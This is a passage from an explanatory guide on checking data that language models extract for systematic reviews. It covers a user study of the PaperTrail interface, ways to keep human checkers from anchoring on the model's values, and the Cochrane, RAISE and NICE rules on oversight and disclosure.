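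Each participant used a different interface for each text. In the ordinary one, clicking on a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer displayed the matching source text. The new interface, PaperTrail, split the answers and the papers into separate claims and matched them. It marked claims in the answer that lacked support and listed relevant claims from the papers that the answer had left out. These are the average scores:

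| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 means the draft stayed unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability were significantly lower with PaperTrail, but the small differences in reliance and confidence could easily be due to chance. The participants became more sceptical of the model but did not edit its text more heavily. More than half mentioned a lack of time, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". They had about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question.

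The experiment has several limits as evidence about audits:

- Reliance measured how much of the text people changed, not whether they corrected its errors. Someone who checked a correct sentence and left it alone would appear to rely on the model completely. The researchers also planted no errors, so they couldn't count how many people missed.
- Both interfaces showed sources, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without them.
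- The results cover 26 of the 38 people who took part. The researchers excluded the other 12 for reasons such as finishing each task in under ten minutes without using the tools. Those people may have been the most inclined to accept the model's text.
- Editing an essay differs from checking a table. A single number with a link is quicker to verify than a paragraph, but a table can contain thousands of numbers, and attention may fade.

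PaperTrail's idea of listing omitted claims may still be useful for data extraction. A similar tool could list the numbers in an article's results tables that no extracted value cites. Its output would need checking too, because PaperTrail's claim extraction found 88% of the reference claims in a test on biomedical abstracts and 62% in one on scientific papers.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe an experiment on another task in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones. If the same is true of data extraction, reviewers should see the source passage but not the model's explanation for its choice.

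Studies of evidence synthesis have measured time more often than missed errors. For example, the six-review study by Gartlehner and colleagues measured the time saved with Claude, but it doesn't show how many of the model's errors the checkers accepted or whether some of the saving came from less careful reading. No published experiment seems to have planted errors in a model's evidence table and counted how many of them the reviewers caught, or randomly assigned reviewers to see the model's values before or after reading the article.

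The closest evidence comes from the two randomised trials described at the start, in which people extracted data from articles. Error rates were slightly higher when a second person checked the first person's extraction than when both worked independently, and seeing the first person's answers may be part of the reason. Reviewers could anchor more on a model's output, because each value may come with a convincing quotation, or less, because they are wary of machines.

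A simple precaution is to show the checker the field definition and the cited page, and reveal the model's value only after they have written down their own. This takes longer, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues warn that people get around or abandon tools that demand too much effort, so it makes sense to reserve the method for outcome data and the random sample. A checker who sees only the cited page can still be misled if the model cited the wrong table, as can EviSearch's verifier.

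### What Cochrane, RAISE and NICE require

Cochrane and three partner organisations let authors extract data with AI but hold them responsible for the result. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, set out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Authors have to show that a tool won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review, and they should use it with human oversight. Their protocol should describe the planned use. If AI extracts data, the finished review should report:

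- the tool, its version and the date of use
- what the authors used it for
- why it is suitable, citing evaluations or a pilot within the review
- any steps they took to verify its output
- their financial and other interests in the tool
- its limitations and their possible effects.

Where practical, authors should also publish their prompts, the outputs and the code. For a review that followed the audit above, the account of verification could be:

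> One reviewer checked every value in the main meta-analysis against the PDF. A second reviewer checked a random sample of 100 other values and found three errors, which we corrected. A third reviewer extracted five randomly chosen articles in full without seeing the model's output.

The four organisations support RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for review authors, software developers and publishers. More than 30 authors from different organisations worked on it, according to slides published by the National Academies in the United States. Its 2026 guidance on choosing tools sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces on its website. They range from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use", and two of those in between have direct consequences for an audit:

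| Category | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| Human verification required | Carefully check the output before using it, which typically means that a person reads all of it and amends it where necessary |
| Requires validation within the review | Test the tool within the review itself and judge its performance adequate, for example comparable to that of people |

A random sample can provide the test for the second category, but it can't replace a full reading where the first category applies. If a different person checks the sample, it can also measure how many errors remain after the full reading. Cochrane's page shows only the part of RAISE's table that covers protocols and searches, so authors have to consult the full guidance to find their extraction tool's category. Cochrane still refers authors to RAISE, most recently in its November 2026 training session, *Building and evaluating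 AI tools*.

Cochrane's rules for rapid reviews, which use quicker methods than a full systematic review, are more explicit about checking. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025), the group responsible for these methods states that review authors should not fully automate any step and that a human reviewer must verify all AI outputs. Authors have to report the tool's role, the extent of human oversight and any validation in an "AI Use Disclosure" section. For a language model, they also have to document the version and the prompts. The group encourages authors to use AI as a second check when only one person extracts the data.

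To argue for human oversight, the group cites a review in which a median of 14% of AI data extractions were incorrect (range 4% to 31%). It also writes that up to 50% of the data elements people extract contain errors. It cites two sources for this, but in one of them, a review by Mathes and colleagues, the figure is a share of reviews, not of data elements.

NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* applies to drug companies and other organisations that submit evidence for NICE evaluations. It requires that AI support people without replacing them, with "a capable and informed human in the loop". Organisations should declare their use of AI, explain why they chose the method, validate it and present the results, describe the human input, and report the risks they identified and what they did about them. They remain accountable for everything they submit.

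NICE's position statement dates from August 2024, when language models were much weaker. *How this position statement was developed* describes data extraction with language models as less well established than using AI for searching and screening. Sonabend-Friend's slides still listed the statement as current guidance in February 2026, but NICE plans to replace it with guidance on best practice.

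None of the three position statements sets a minimum sample size or a maximum error rate. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) surveyed 92 people because it was unclear how accurate reviews that use AI should be. For now, each team has to choose its own error limit and should state it in the protocol, before the audit. To meet a limit of 1% for outcome data, a team would have to check at least 300 values and find no errors. Many meta-analyses contain fewer than 300 values, so their teams would have to check every one.

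Cochrane's CESAR study may show how much human checking adds. It is testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which Cochrane selected from 48 submissions but has not formally endorsed. According to slides published by the National Academies, the study will compare human-only, semi-automated and fully automated methods within ongoing Cochrane reviews.
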